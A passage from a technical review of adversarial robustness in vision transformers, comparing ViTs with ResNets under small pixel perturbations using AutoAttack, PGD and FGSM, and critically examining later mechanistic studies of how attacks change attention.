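- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, by treating the boundary as locally flat. It aims at the same nine classes.
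- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, judging only by the scores that come out, for up to 5,000 queries.

The new loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio. Its untargeted form is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\text{highest wrong logit} - \text{correct logit}}{\text{highest logit} - \text{third-highest logit}}$$

The numerator is the Carlini–Wagner margin. The denominator is another difference of logits, so multiplying all of a network's logits by the same large number, which changes none of its decisions, does not weaken the attack.

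Croce and Hein combined attacks because any single attack can fail badly on some model, and because two attacks that succeed equally often may succeed on different images. Both effects appear in their results on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to eight levels. The table gives accuracies in percent for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues and for defences published in 2020 by Tianyu Pang and colleagues and by Chang Xiao and colleagues.

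| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four together | Reported by its designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Testing with APGD-CE alone would have given the second model a robust accuracy of 89%, when the true figure was zero. FAB found no adversarial examples on the third model, whose accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. The attack without gradients did best on that model, a sign of gradient masking. The first model lost only three points, which fits the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient attack, at least on networks trained against PGD.

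Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 models without random parts and measured a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For one of the 49, an adversarially trained ImageNet model, they measured 27.6% accuracy under pixel changes of up to four levels, compared with a reported 33.4%. They also tested nine random defences, averaging 20 gradients per step as in EOT, and measured a lower accuracy than reported for all of them.

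AutoAttack applies the same fixed settings to every model, while Tramèr and colleagues argued that no fixed attack could be enough. These positions are largely compatible, because Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench ranking made it the standard test and covered more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The ranking lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best-known accuracy, which may be lower if someone has designed an attack for that particular defence. This second figure matters most for defences that clean the image, because later ones such as diffusion purification combine random steps with a very long computation, and either can make a standard attack fail.

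## 2021: the first tests of vision transformers at one intensity level

Between March and June 2021, less than a year after the vision transformer appeared, four groups tested it with attacks developed on convolutional networks. Two of them tested attacks that could change each pixel value by at most one intensity level, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues at Google reported the most complete figures.

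### One level on 1,000 photographs

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared vision transformers with ResNets, the most common family of convolutional networks. They tested the Base and Large (307 million parameters) sizes of transformer, with patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. A ResNet's name gives its number of layers and its width, so ResNet-101x3 has 101 layers, each three times as wide as usual. Some models were trained only on ImageNet, while others were first trained on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images) or JFT-300M (a Google collection of 300 million images) and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

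The attacker knew each model's weights and could change every colour value by up to one level. FGSM made the full change in one step. PGD took eight steps of an eighth of a level, so a value moved by a full level only if its gradient kept the same sign in all eight steps. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with each transformer beside the ResNet the researchers paired it with.

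| Training data before fine-tuning | Transformer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | ResNet | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | ViT-B/16 | 77.8 | 30.6 | 14.3 | 101x1 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 73.0 | 31.5 | 17.2 | 50x3 | 80.6 | 22.1 | 4.8 |
| | ViT-L/16 | 75.4 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 101x3 | 80.2 | 23.6 | 7.3 |
| | ViT-L/32 | 71.5 | 26.3 | 16.0 | 152x4 | 80.0 | 33.3 | 10.5 |
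| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 83.4 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 101x1 | 82.1 | 33.5 | 10.5 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 81.1 | 36.7 | 15.9 | 50x3 | 84.4 | 42.2 | 13.0 |
| | ViT-L/16 | 85.3 | 40.5 | 16.2 | 101x3 | 85.8 | 44.4 | 14.4 |
| | ViT-L/32 | 81.9 | 41.6 | 24.7 | 152x4 | 84.6 | 47.2 | 13.9 |
| JFT-300M | ViT-B/16 | 85.6 | 22.9 | 5.4 | 101x1 | 82.2 | 30.6 | 8.1 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 81.2 | 25.7 | 9.5 | 50x3 | 83.9 | 40.0 | 13.4 |
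| | ViT-L/16 | 86.4 | 43.2 | 19.7 | 101x3 | 86.1 | 48.8 | 19.5 |
| | ViT-L/32 | 86.7 | 40.9 | 17.6 | 152x4 | 86.1 | 52.7 | 17.9 |

Every model's accuracy was below 25% under PGD. FGSM also reduced accuracy substantially, but PGD reduced it further for every model, so even within one intensity level the loss is not close enough to linear for a single step to find all the adversarial examples. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

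Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more robust, and that more pre-training data helps. All four ResNets were more accurate under PGD after pre-training on either larger collection, but the Base transformers were less accurate. ViT-B/16's accuracy under PGD fell from 14.3% to 10.3% and then 5.4% as the collections grew, while its clean accuracy rose by almost eight points. ViT-L/16 improved from 13.0% to 19.7% under PGD over the same range. Model size made no useful difference to the robustness of transformers trained on ImageNet alone, but it made a large difference for those with 16-pixel patches pre-trained on JFT-300M.

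In five of six comparisons, transformers with 32-pixel patches also kept 3 to 8.5 points more accuracy under PGD than those of the same size with 16-pixel patches. The linear argument about the patch embedding would, if anything, imply the opposite, because a filter over a 32-pixel patch sums 3,072 colour values instead of 768. Robustness to one-level changes therefore depends on more than the first layer.

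The choice of attack also changes which family looks stronger. Among models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, every ResNet beat its paired transformer under FGSM, but under PGD three of the transformers did better and the fourth pair tied. Among those pre-trained on JFT-300M, the ResNets led by 6 to 14 points under FGSM and by at most 4 under PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues think the patch embedding makes a transformer's first gradient follow a pattern coordinated over a wider area, which suits a single-step attack. After several steps the difference disappears. PGD is the better test of robustness because it caused more errors in every model.

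Even the PGD figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and eight steps is a short attack by later standards. However, the test may favour the attacker, because PGD's eight steps leave changes in multiples of a quarter of a level and the researchers do not mention rounding them to whole levels. They also resized most images to 384 × 384 pixels before the attack, which gives the attacker 442,368 values to change, nearly three times as many as at 224 × 224.

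### Patterns that follow the patches, and seldom transfer

Bhojanapalli and colleagues magnified the PGD perturbations until they were visible. The perturbations for transformers showed a grid aligned with the borders between patches, while those for ResNets had no grid and looked more disordered. In both families, the changes were largest around the main object. Every PGD step had the same size, so the smaller changes elsewhere mean that the gradient's sign flipped more often there.

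The chain rule gives a likely reason for the grid. If $z_p = x_p E$ is the embedding of patch $p$, the gradient with respect to its colour values is

$$\nabla_{x_p} J = (\nabla_{z_p} J)\, E^{\top}$$

All 768 colour values in a patch get their gradients from the same vector, $\nabla_{z_p} J$, through the same filters. The neighbouring patch has its own vector, so the gradient pattern can change abruptly at the border. A ResNet has no such borders because its first filters overlap as they slide across the image.

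At one intensity level, perturbations made against one family hardly worked on the other, as might be expected given how different they were. For the models pre-trained on JFT-300M, the next table gives each target model's accuracy on images perturbed with PGD against its partner, and the drop from clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Pair | ResNet, attacked through the transformer | Transformer, attacked through the ResNet |
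|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 | 79.7% (−2.5) | 85.2% (−0.4) |
| ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x3 | 82.2% (−1.7) | 80.9% (−0.3) |
| ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 | 84.3% (−1.8) | 85.8% (−0.6) |
| ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152x4 | 85.4% (−0.7) | 86.5% (−0.2) |

The drops were similarly small for the other training collections and for FGSM. The largest drop across all 48 combinations of pair, training data, direction and attack was 2.7 points. If an attacker has only a ResNet and uses these standard attacks, a one-level change therefore has almost no effect on a vision transformer.

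Larger pixel changes help such an attacker somewhat. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) allowed changes of nearly 16 levels on ImageNet. They took 1,000 images that both models in a pair classified correctly, and reported the most successful of three attacks. ViT-L/16 misclassified 11.8% of the images perturbed against a ResNet-50, while that ResNet misclassified 34.3% of those perturbed against ViT-L/16. As with one-level changes, perturbations made against transformers work better on convolutional networks than the reverse.

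Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that FGSM images transferred well between plain vision transformers of different sizes, in tests that allowed pixel changes of up to about 25 levels. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did not test one transformer's perturbations on another at one level, so their low figures don't show that a transformer would withstand an attacker who has a similar model.

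### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Shao and colleagues argued that vision transformers are more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks. They attacked publicly available models, each on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 40 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack. Their perturbation budgets of 0.003 and 0.005 fall on either side of one intensity level, at about 0.77 and 1.3 levels. They also tested 0.001, about a quarter of a level.

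| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.77 level | PGD, 1.3 levels | AutoAttack, 0.26 level | AutoAttack, 0.77 level | AutoAttack, 1.3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 24.6 | 10.2 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 14.6 | 6.0 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 23.4 | 9.9 | 46.6 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7 | 37.0 | 20.1 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 8.4 |
| Swin-S (attention within local windows) | 81.8 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
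| ResNet-50 (32x4d variant) | 77.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

At a quarter of a level, the plain vision transformers still classified about three times as many images correctly as the ResNets. By one level, the advantage had shrunk to a few percentage points, because AutoAttack made all the models misclassify nearly every image. The PGD results for ViT-B/16 agree well with the Google test, where the model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had 10.3% accuracy at one level, between the 14.6% and 6.0% found here. The corresponding AutoAttack results, 5.4% and 0.6%, suggest that a stronger attack at one level would have left Google's model with very low accuracy.

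The results of the two attacks differ most for Swin. At a quarter of a level, this transformer kept 40.0% accuracy under PGD but only 7.9% under AutoAttack, less than either ResNet. A comparison using only PGD would have ranked it well above both ResNets.

The results of the two other groups that attacked transformers in 2021 support the claim less. Mahmood and colleagues ran six white-box attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images per model. When pixels could change by nearly 16 levels, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and APGD each reduced every ImageNet model to 0% accuracy, whatever its family. They concluded that transformers are no more secure than other models against white-box attacks, but changes that large cannot show whether the models differ at one level.

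In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) tested changes of one intensity level on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly. They write in the abstract that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, but they report mixed results for the individual attacks. Under ten-step PGD, ViT-S/16 resisted best, the ResNets did about as well as ViT-L/16, and ViT-B/16 did worse than the ResNets. Under FGSM, ViT-L/16 beat the ResNets, which beat the two smaller plain transformers.

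In the main reply, *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier comparisons set small ResNets against much larger transformers, and that the models had been trained on different data, for different lengths of time and with different methods. They trained a ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) and a small transformer called DeiT-S (about 22 million) on ImageNet alone, for 100 passes through the data. The ResNet-50 classified 76.9% of unaltered images correctly, and DeiT-S 76.8%.

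Under AutoAttack at a quarter of a level, on all 50,000 validation images, the transformer trained by Bai and colleagues kept 22.1% accuracy and their ResNet 17.8%, a gap of about four points. In the earlier tests by Shao and colleagues, with the same attack and budget, a downloaded DeiT-S kept 30.2% and the ResNet-50 variant 13.2%, a gap of 17 points. At four levels, both models trained by Bai and colleagues fell to zero. Their paper does not give a result at one level.

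They then repeated the comparison with adversarial training at four levels. Under AutoAttack at that budget, the transformer kept 35.5% accuracy and the ResNet 26.4%. ResNets normally use ReLU, a function with a sharp corner at zero, while transformers use the smooth GELU. With GELU in place of ReLU, the ResNet also kept 35.5%.

The transformer and the ResNet were trained only approximately alike in these experiments. The transformer kept its own optimiser and its strong data augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained it by the ResNet's method, its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD dropped from 40.3% to 31.9%. The ResNet's training became unstable or collapsed with the transformer's optimiser or augmentation. Shao and colleagues defend their use of downloaded models by arguing that a single training method could favour one family.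 Their approach is reasonable for someone choosing among finished models, but it can't show that the architecture causes the difference.

The table gives a good reason to doubt that architecture explains the difference in robustness between the plain ViT-B/16 and the ResNets. It includes a second ViT-B/16 with the same architecture, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights at which the loss stays low even when the weights change slightly. This training used no adversarial images and no large pre-training collection. At 0.77 of a level, the second model kept 26.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 5.4% for the plain model. That gap is about four times as large as the one between the plain ViT-B/16 and the ResNets.

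Later work also found that convolutional networks can gain robustness from parts of the transformer's design other than attention. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had 28.1% accuracy under attacks that change pixels by up to four levels. They gave it a first layer that cuts the image into patches, GELU activations, and wider convolutions that process each channel separately, which together raised this accuracy to 35.0% without attention. At four levels, the patch-cutting layer alone did not help, and GELU alone added only 1.5 points.

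These studies therefore support only a narrow version of the claim, that plain vision transformers available in 2021 withstood changes of a fraction of a level better than the available ResNets did. At a full level, a strong attack broke nearly all of both, and the studies do not show that attention itself protects a model. They also provide little evidence about later encoders such as Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are vision transformers trained without labels. Changing the training method can move one architecture from 5.4% to 26.0%, so only a direct test can establish how a newly trained model behaves at one level.

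### Simple filters in front of a transformer

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested whether image filters that need little computation could undo the attacks. A median filter replaced each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Another method compressed the image as a JPEG at quality 65, and another cropped two pixels from each edge and enlarged the rest. Non-local means averaged each small area with similar ones nearby. Total variation minimisation produced a smoother picture close to the input while keeping strong edges.

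The table below shows their results for PGD at four levels, with error rates converted into the share of images classified correctly. In each cell, the first figure is for an attack that ignored the filters, and the second is for one that used EOT to find perturbations that worked across all five filters. T2T-ViT-24 is a hybrid that merges neighbouring pieces of the image step by step before the main transformer layers.

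| Filter | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | T2T-ViT-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Median | 2.8 / 2.1 | 38.6 / 4.3 | 47.7 / 5.4 |
| JPEG | 9.8 / 5.2 | 72.1 / 14.6 | 76.1 / 29.9 |
| Crop and enlarge | 3.6 / 4.4 | 13.2 / 20.6 | 32.6 / 36.2 |
| Non-local means | 64.1 / 13.6 | 73.1 / 18.7 | 81.9 / 34.0 |
| Total variation | 41.5 / 5.6 | 73.7 / 11.0 | 78.8 / 17.9 |

JPEG compression restored the correct classification for most of the ResNet's images but hardly any of the plain transformer's. Aldahdooh and colleagues explain that the first three methods mainly affect high frequencies (detail that changes from one pixel to the next), which plain transformers depend on less. But they also describe the perturbations against ResNets as concentrated in low frequencies, and those against transformers as spread over the whole range. If so, removing high frequencies should have helped the transformers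 more.

An experiment by Shao and colleagues fits the results better. They computed ordinary PGD perturbations, split them into frequencies and added only some of these to the image. At 0.77 of a level, the high frequencies alone reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 variant to 17.1%, but that of ViT-B/16 only to 53.1%. Much of the attack on the ResNet was therefore in high frequencies, which a filter can remove. The hybrid resembled the ResNet: the high frequencies alone reduced its accuracy to 31.1%, while the low frequencies alone reduced it only from 82.2% to 79.2%. That matches how well it responded to JPEG compression.

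This does not explain everything, because the low frequencies alone lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and the ResNet by about 11 points each. The rest of the explanation may lie in frequencies the experiment did not test. Its two filters passed blocks of 32 × 32 and 192 × 192 frequencies out of 224 × 224, so about a quarter of all frequencies appeared in neither test. If the blocks sat at opposite corners, the missing quarter held patterns that change slowly in one direction and quickly in the other. Patterns that run along the edges of patches have this form. None of these studies tested whether those patterns make the attack work on plain transformers.

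Damage to the picture itself is a less likely cause. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by noise, blur, simulated weather and compression. ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, classified 65.8% of them correctly, compared with 58.1% for the paired ResNet.

Non-local means helped the plain transformer, but accuracy fell from 64.1% to 13.6% when the attacker took the filters into account. Even 13.6% may overstate the protection, because the attack had to find one perturbation for five different filters, and an attacker who knows which filter is in use can target it alone. A filter may do better against a one-level attack because the perturbation it has to remove is weaker. Aldahdooh and colleagues also applied the filters to one-level attacks and describe the same general pattern, but the EOT test they tabulate used only four-level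 changes.

Shao and colleagues instead tried denoised randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image, cleans each copy with a trained denoiser, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. The margin of the vote gives an L2 radius within which the answer is correct with high probability. ViT-S/16 classified 5.0% of the noisy images correctly without the denoiser and 64.8% with it. Its certified accuracy was 59.4% at a radius of 0.1 and 20.4% at 0.8, compared with 45.8% and 12.7% for a ResNet-50. At 0.9, every model's certified accuracy was zero. A one-level change to every pixel value has an L2 norm of 1.52, so the method could not guarantee any answer against all one-level changes.

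## 2021 to 2026: what small perturbations do to attention inside the model

The 2021 tests counted wrong labels but did not show whether perturbations caused them by changing the attention maps, the patch vectors that the maps mix, or both. Later studies ran the same model on a clean image and its attacked copy and compared what happened inside the model. Few of these studies used changes near one level, and they did not all measure the same thing.

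### How to measure a change in attention

ViT-B/16 produces 144 attention maps for one image, containing about 5.6 million weights in total. Any practical comparison has to compress these maps, which always loses some information.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for language models in 2020, turns all the maps into one picture. It averages the heads of each layer into a single map $\bar{A}_\ell$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

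$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{A}_{12} + I)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{A}_{11} + I)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{A}_{1} + I)$$

The CLS token's row of $R$ estimates how much each patch contributes to the output. The Pearson correlation between the clean and attacked versions of that row is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 if they have no linear relation. Rollout omits the value vectors and the MLP blocks. It also averages the heads, so opposite changes in two heads can cancel out.

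Other measures keep the layers apart. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, compared the clean and altered maps in each layer by their squared difference and their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. They also computed the entropy of each row of a map:

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

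Attention entropy is zero if a patch attends to a single patch, and reaches its maximum, log 197 ≈ 5.28, if it attends to all patches equally. It measures how widely attention spreads but not which patches receive it.

The three-patch example earlier shows how much these measures can miss. Two of the weights, 0.49 and 0.40, swapped places, which reversed the sign of the output. By all four measures, though, the change is small or zero. The entropy is the same, since the three weights were only reordered. The squared difference is 0.016, the cosine similarity 0.98 and the Pearson correlation 0.90. Conversely, a large change in a row of the map has no effect if later layers do not use that patch.

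Instead of comparing attention maps, one can compare the patch vectors and the CLS vector that each layer outputs, usually by cosine similarity. This measure reflects changes from every source, including the MLP blocks, so it can't attribute a change to attention. It can also understate changes that affect the label. If a vector of length 10 moves by 1 at a right angle to itself, the cosine similarity is still 0.995, but the label can change if the classifier head depends strongly on that direction. Gao and colleagues addressed this by applying the classifier head to the CLS vector after every layer, to see which label the model would give at that point. The head was trained only on the last layer's output, so its results for early layers are less reliable.

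Gao and colleagues applied these measures to photographs degraded by blur and random noise rather than by an optimised attack. In ViT-B/16, the difference in entropy between clean and degraded images changed sign between the early and later layers. It is hard to tell whether attention became more or less concentrated, because the paper interprets a negative difference as more concentrated attention on the degraded image, and later says the same of a large positive difference.

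### Attention maps at about 50 decibels

The measurement closest to one level comes from Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). Kim and colleagues built one attack that rescales the magnitudes, one that shifts the phases and one that changes the pixel values directly. Each minimises

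$$\lambda \cdot L_2(X', X) - \text{CE}(f(X'), y)$$

where $X'$ is the attacked image, $L_2$ is its distance from the original $X$, and CE is the usual classification loss for the correct label $y$. A large λ keeps the change small, and a small λ gives priority to causing an error.

They then computed rollout maps for DeiT-S before and after each attack. The attacked images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 50 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.8 of a level. The average correlation between clean and attacked maps was 0.873 for the magnitude attack, 0.886 for the phase attack and 0.918 for the pixel attack, so the model drew on much the same parts of the image as before.

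The paper states that the phase attack shifts attention most, and suggests that this explains why models are more vulnerable to it. But the magnitude attack has the lowest average correlation, which means it shifts attention most. The explanation also doesn't fit DeiT-S, on which the pixel attack was especially effective but shifted attention the least. The phase attack was the strongest against the plain vision transformers and Swin. Kim and colleagues describe DeiT-S as an exception and attribute its vulnerability to the pixel attack to its training, in which it learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

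That is only a weak reason to doubt that the size of the shift determines whether an attack succeeds. Kim and colleagues report low success rates above roughly 45 to 50 decibels, and they don't say whether the averages include images on which the attack failed. Comparing successful and failed attacks of equal strength would have been more informative. They also give no correlation for random noise at 50 decibels or for two unrelated photographs, so it is hard to judge whether 0.918 indicates a small shift or a large one. The attacks had no L∞ limit, so individual colour values may have changed by several levels even though the typical change was less than one.

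Another of their experiments suggests that tests with larger changes may not show what a one-level change does. They moved in a straight line from the clean image to the attacked one and tracked the output of the layer just before the classifier head. If the model responded linearly, this output would also move in a straight line, but in ViT-B and Swin-B it turned sharply at some points along the path of the pixel attack. A small step along an attack can therefore push the model's features in a different direction from the full attack.

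### Where the change grows

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) traced the disturbance through the 12 layers of ViT-B, numbered 0 to 11. They took five images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and paired each image with a random target image from another class. They then altered each original image until its final CLS vector nearly matched its target's, which gave 500 pairs of clean and attacked images.

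They give no L∞ budget and don't state the scale of the pixel values. The attack stopped after 2,000 steps, or earlier if the cosine similarity to the target reached 0.97 and the L2 distance from the original was at most 36. A distance of 36 means a typical change of about 24 levels per colour value if the scale is 0–1, but less than a tenth of a level if it is 0–255. The results show how a disturbance can grow inside the model, but not how fast a one-level disturbance grows.

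| Layers | CLS vector, clean and attacked | Patch vectors, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Very similar | 80–100% have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
| 3–8 | Slowly diverge | Diverge, mainly in the outputs of the MLP blocks |
| 9–11 | Diverge sharply, and the attacked vector approaches the target's | Diverge strongly, especially in the outputs of the attention blocks |

The vectors diverge sharply at the end partly because the attack was designed to move the final CLS vector. The change stayed small through the first three layers, which is more informative. The vectors also stayed more similar after each residual connection than in the block outputs, as expected if each block adds a fairly small correction to a vector that the perturbation has barely changed.

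Islam and colleagues also estimated the importance of individual neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient. They listed the most important 0.1% to 2% for the clean and the attacked image, and measured the share of the attacked list that was absent from the clean one. With the longer lists, this share was low in layers 0–2, reached 30–40% in the middle layers and peaked at 60–70% in the later ones, before dropping in the final layer. It rose earlier and further in the MLP blocks than in the attention blocks. Changes in the gradients may explain part of the difference between the lists, since a neuron can join the attacked list without any change in its activation.

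The study concludes that the MLP blocks are the most susceptible part of the network. Its neuron counts and its results for the middle layers support this, but it reports that the attention outputs diverge the most in layers 9–11. An attention output combines the attention map with the value vectors and one more matrix, so it can change a great deal while the map stays the same. The study therefore shows that the disturbance passes through both kinds of block, but does not show how much the attention maps change.

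### Attention as a difference of two maps

Some researchers have tried to make attention less sensitive to irrelevant parts of the input by changing how the model computes it. Differential attention, which Tianzhu Ye and colleagues introduced in a language model, computes two maps from separate queries and keys and subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{output} = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)\,V$$

Here λ is a learned number that usually starts at 0.8. The subtraction is meant to remove what the two maps have in common. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the subtraction can amplify a small perturbation instead of cancelling it.

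They start from the gradients of the two maps with respect to the perturbation. With θ as the angle between those gradients, the gradient of the difference satisfies

$$\|\nabla A_{\text{DA}}\|^2 = \|\nabla A_1\|^2 + \lambda^2\|\nabla A_2\|^2 - 2\lambda\,\|\nabla A_1\|\,\|\nabla A_2\|\cos\theta$$

This is the law of cosines, which holds if the norm is the Euclidean length of all the entries taken together. If both gradients have length 1 and λ is 0.8, the gradient of the difference has length 0.2 when they point the same way, 1.28 when they are at right angles and 1.8 when they point in opposite directions. Subtraction therefore reduces a disturbance that affects both maps alike and amplifies one that pushes them apart.

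Whether differential attention is more sensitive than ordinary attention also depends on γ, the length of the gradient of $A_1$ divided by that of an ordinary attention map. If γ is 1, differential attention is more sensitive in this example whenever cos θ is below 0.4. If γ is 0.5, it is less sensitive even when the gradients are fully opposed, because 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, which is below 1. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposed gradients, since subtraction works best when the maps differ where it matters. This is plausible but not conclusive, because two maps can have very different weights in the same place and still respond to a perturbation in the same direction. Their measurements support the claim better, since the gradients were usually opposed in their single-layer models.

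They then bound the sensitivity of each kind of attention from above by its gradient, and divide one bound by the other to bound the ratio of the sensitivities. This is invalid because dividing two upper bounds does not necessarily bound the ratio. If the true sensitivities are 1 and 0.5 and the upper bounds are 1 and 2, the true ratio is 2, but the bounds give 0.5. Even a valid upper bound on the ratio could not show that differential attention is the more sensitive of the two.

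They also argue that differential attention is fragile in shallow models and robust in deep ones. For $D$ layers, they compare $(\bar{\alpha}\bar{L}_{\text{DA}})^D$ with $(\bar{L}_{\text{base}})^D$, where each $\bar{L}$ is an average sensitivity per layer and $\bar{\alpha}$ is a reduction due to cancellation. They claim that the two bounds cross at some depth. But with fixed averages, the smaller of $\bar{\alpha}\bar{L}_{\text{DA}}$ and $\bar{L}_{\text{base}}$ gives the smaller bound at every depth, so the order never reverses. The factor $\bar{\alpha}$ also counts the cancellation twice, because $\bar{L}_{\text{DA}}$ is already the sensitivity of the map after subtraction.

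The experiments do not depend on the proofs, and several used a perturbation size of exactly one level. Takahashi and colleagues trained small transformers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD. The table gives the share of attacks that changed the predicted label in a model with a single layer of differential attention.

| Starting value of λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
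| Attack success at 1/255 | 40.7% | 67.7% | 85.0% | 75.3% | 49.6% | 41.6% |

Attack success rises as the starting value of λ increases to its default, then halves. The formula would predict a steady rise if the gradients stayed opposed and kept the same lengths. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much subtraction makes the model less vulnerable. Since λ changes during training, its starting value may also affect the gradients, which the formula takes as given.

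In deeper models on the same data, one-level attacks succeeded less often as layers were added, and differential attention eventually did better than ordinary attention. Four-level attacks succeeded at a high rate against both. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, differential attention still did worse at one level with four layers. The attack succeeded against 28.2% of images, compared with 23.1% for ordinary attention. Four-level attacks succeeded against 63.2% of images with differential attention and 64.9% with ordinary attention.

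Takahashi and colleagues also estimated how strongly the attention maps respond to noise. The average response per layer was higher in deeper models, but one-level attacks on the deeper CIFAR-10 models succeeded less often. Models with more sensitive maps were therefore not more vulnerable to these attacks. The comparison is imperfect because they estimated sensitivity from random noise of up to eight levels, which can miss the few directions that an attacker would use.

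### Is sparse attention easier to attack?

In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) connect vulnerability with how widely attention spreads. Their model detects and locates anomalies, such as defects in manufactured parts or tumours in brain scans. They grouped brain scans by the average number of patches that each patch draws on in the last layer. PGD reduced performance less in the groups with more widely spread attention, both before and after adversarial training. This is a correlation, and scans with widely spread attention may be easier to classify for other reasons.

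They also offer a derivation. Let $S$ be the attention map, $R$ the change that the attacker wants in the layer's output, and δ the change in the patch vectors needed to produce it. They obtain

$$\|\delta\| \leq \lambda_{\max}(S^{+})\,\|U\|$$

where $S^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $S$ (the nearest thing to an inverse when there is none), $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, and $U$ combines $R$ with the change in the attention map. If every patch draws only on itself, the eigenvalue is 1. They say that it is usually larger for more widely spread attention, and conclude that the attacker then needs a larger change.

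The inequality does not support this conclusion because it sets an upper limit on δ. Showing that an attacker needs a large change requires a lower limit, such as $\|\delta\| \geq \|U\|/\|S\|$, which follows from the same equation if the matrices are invertible.

The eigenvalue also doesn't behave as the argument requires. Suppose each of two patches gives a weight of 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to the other. The largest eigenvalue of the pseudo-inverse is then 1.25. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 5. With equal weights, which spread attention as widely as possible, it falls to 1, the same value as when each patch attends only to itself.

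The underlying idea is partly right, because averaging over many patches weakens changes that differ from patch to patch. But the weights in each row of an attention map add up to one, so a change that is the same in every value vector passes through at full strength, however widely attention spreads. The derivation also leaves out that a concentrated map can be hard to shift, as the earlier example with scores of 6, 1 and 0 showed.

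Nafez and colleagues support their claim better with a training experiment. They trained the model on perturbed images with and without a penalty that discourages very small attention weights in the last layer. They measured performance as the chance that the model gives a random anomalous image a higher score than a random normal one. Under a 1,000-step PGD attack with changes of up to eight levels, the penalty raised this chance from 60.7% to 71.1% on one industrial dataset, and by 8 to 11 points on each of four datasets. Performance on clean images fell by one to three points. Making the penalty five times as strong removed much of the benefit.

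So encouraging widely spread attention helped these adversarially trained detectors against eight-level pixel changes. The result doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary classifier facing one-level changes. It also doesn't show that the flatter attention maps themselves provided the protection, because the penalty affects all the weights during training.

### Cause or symptom
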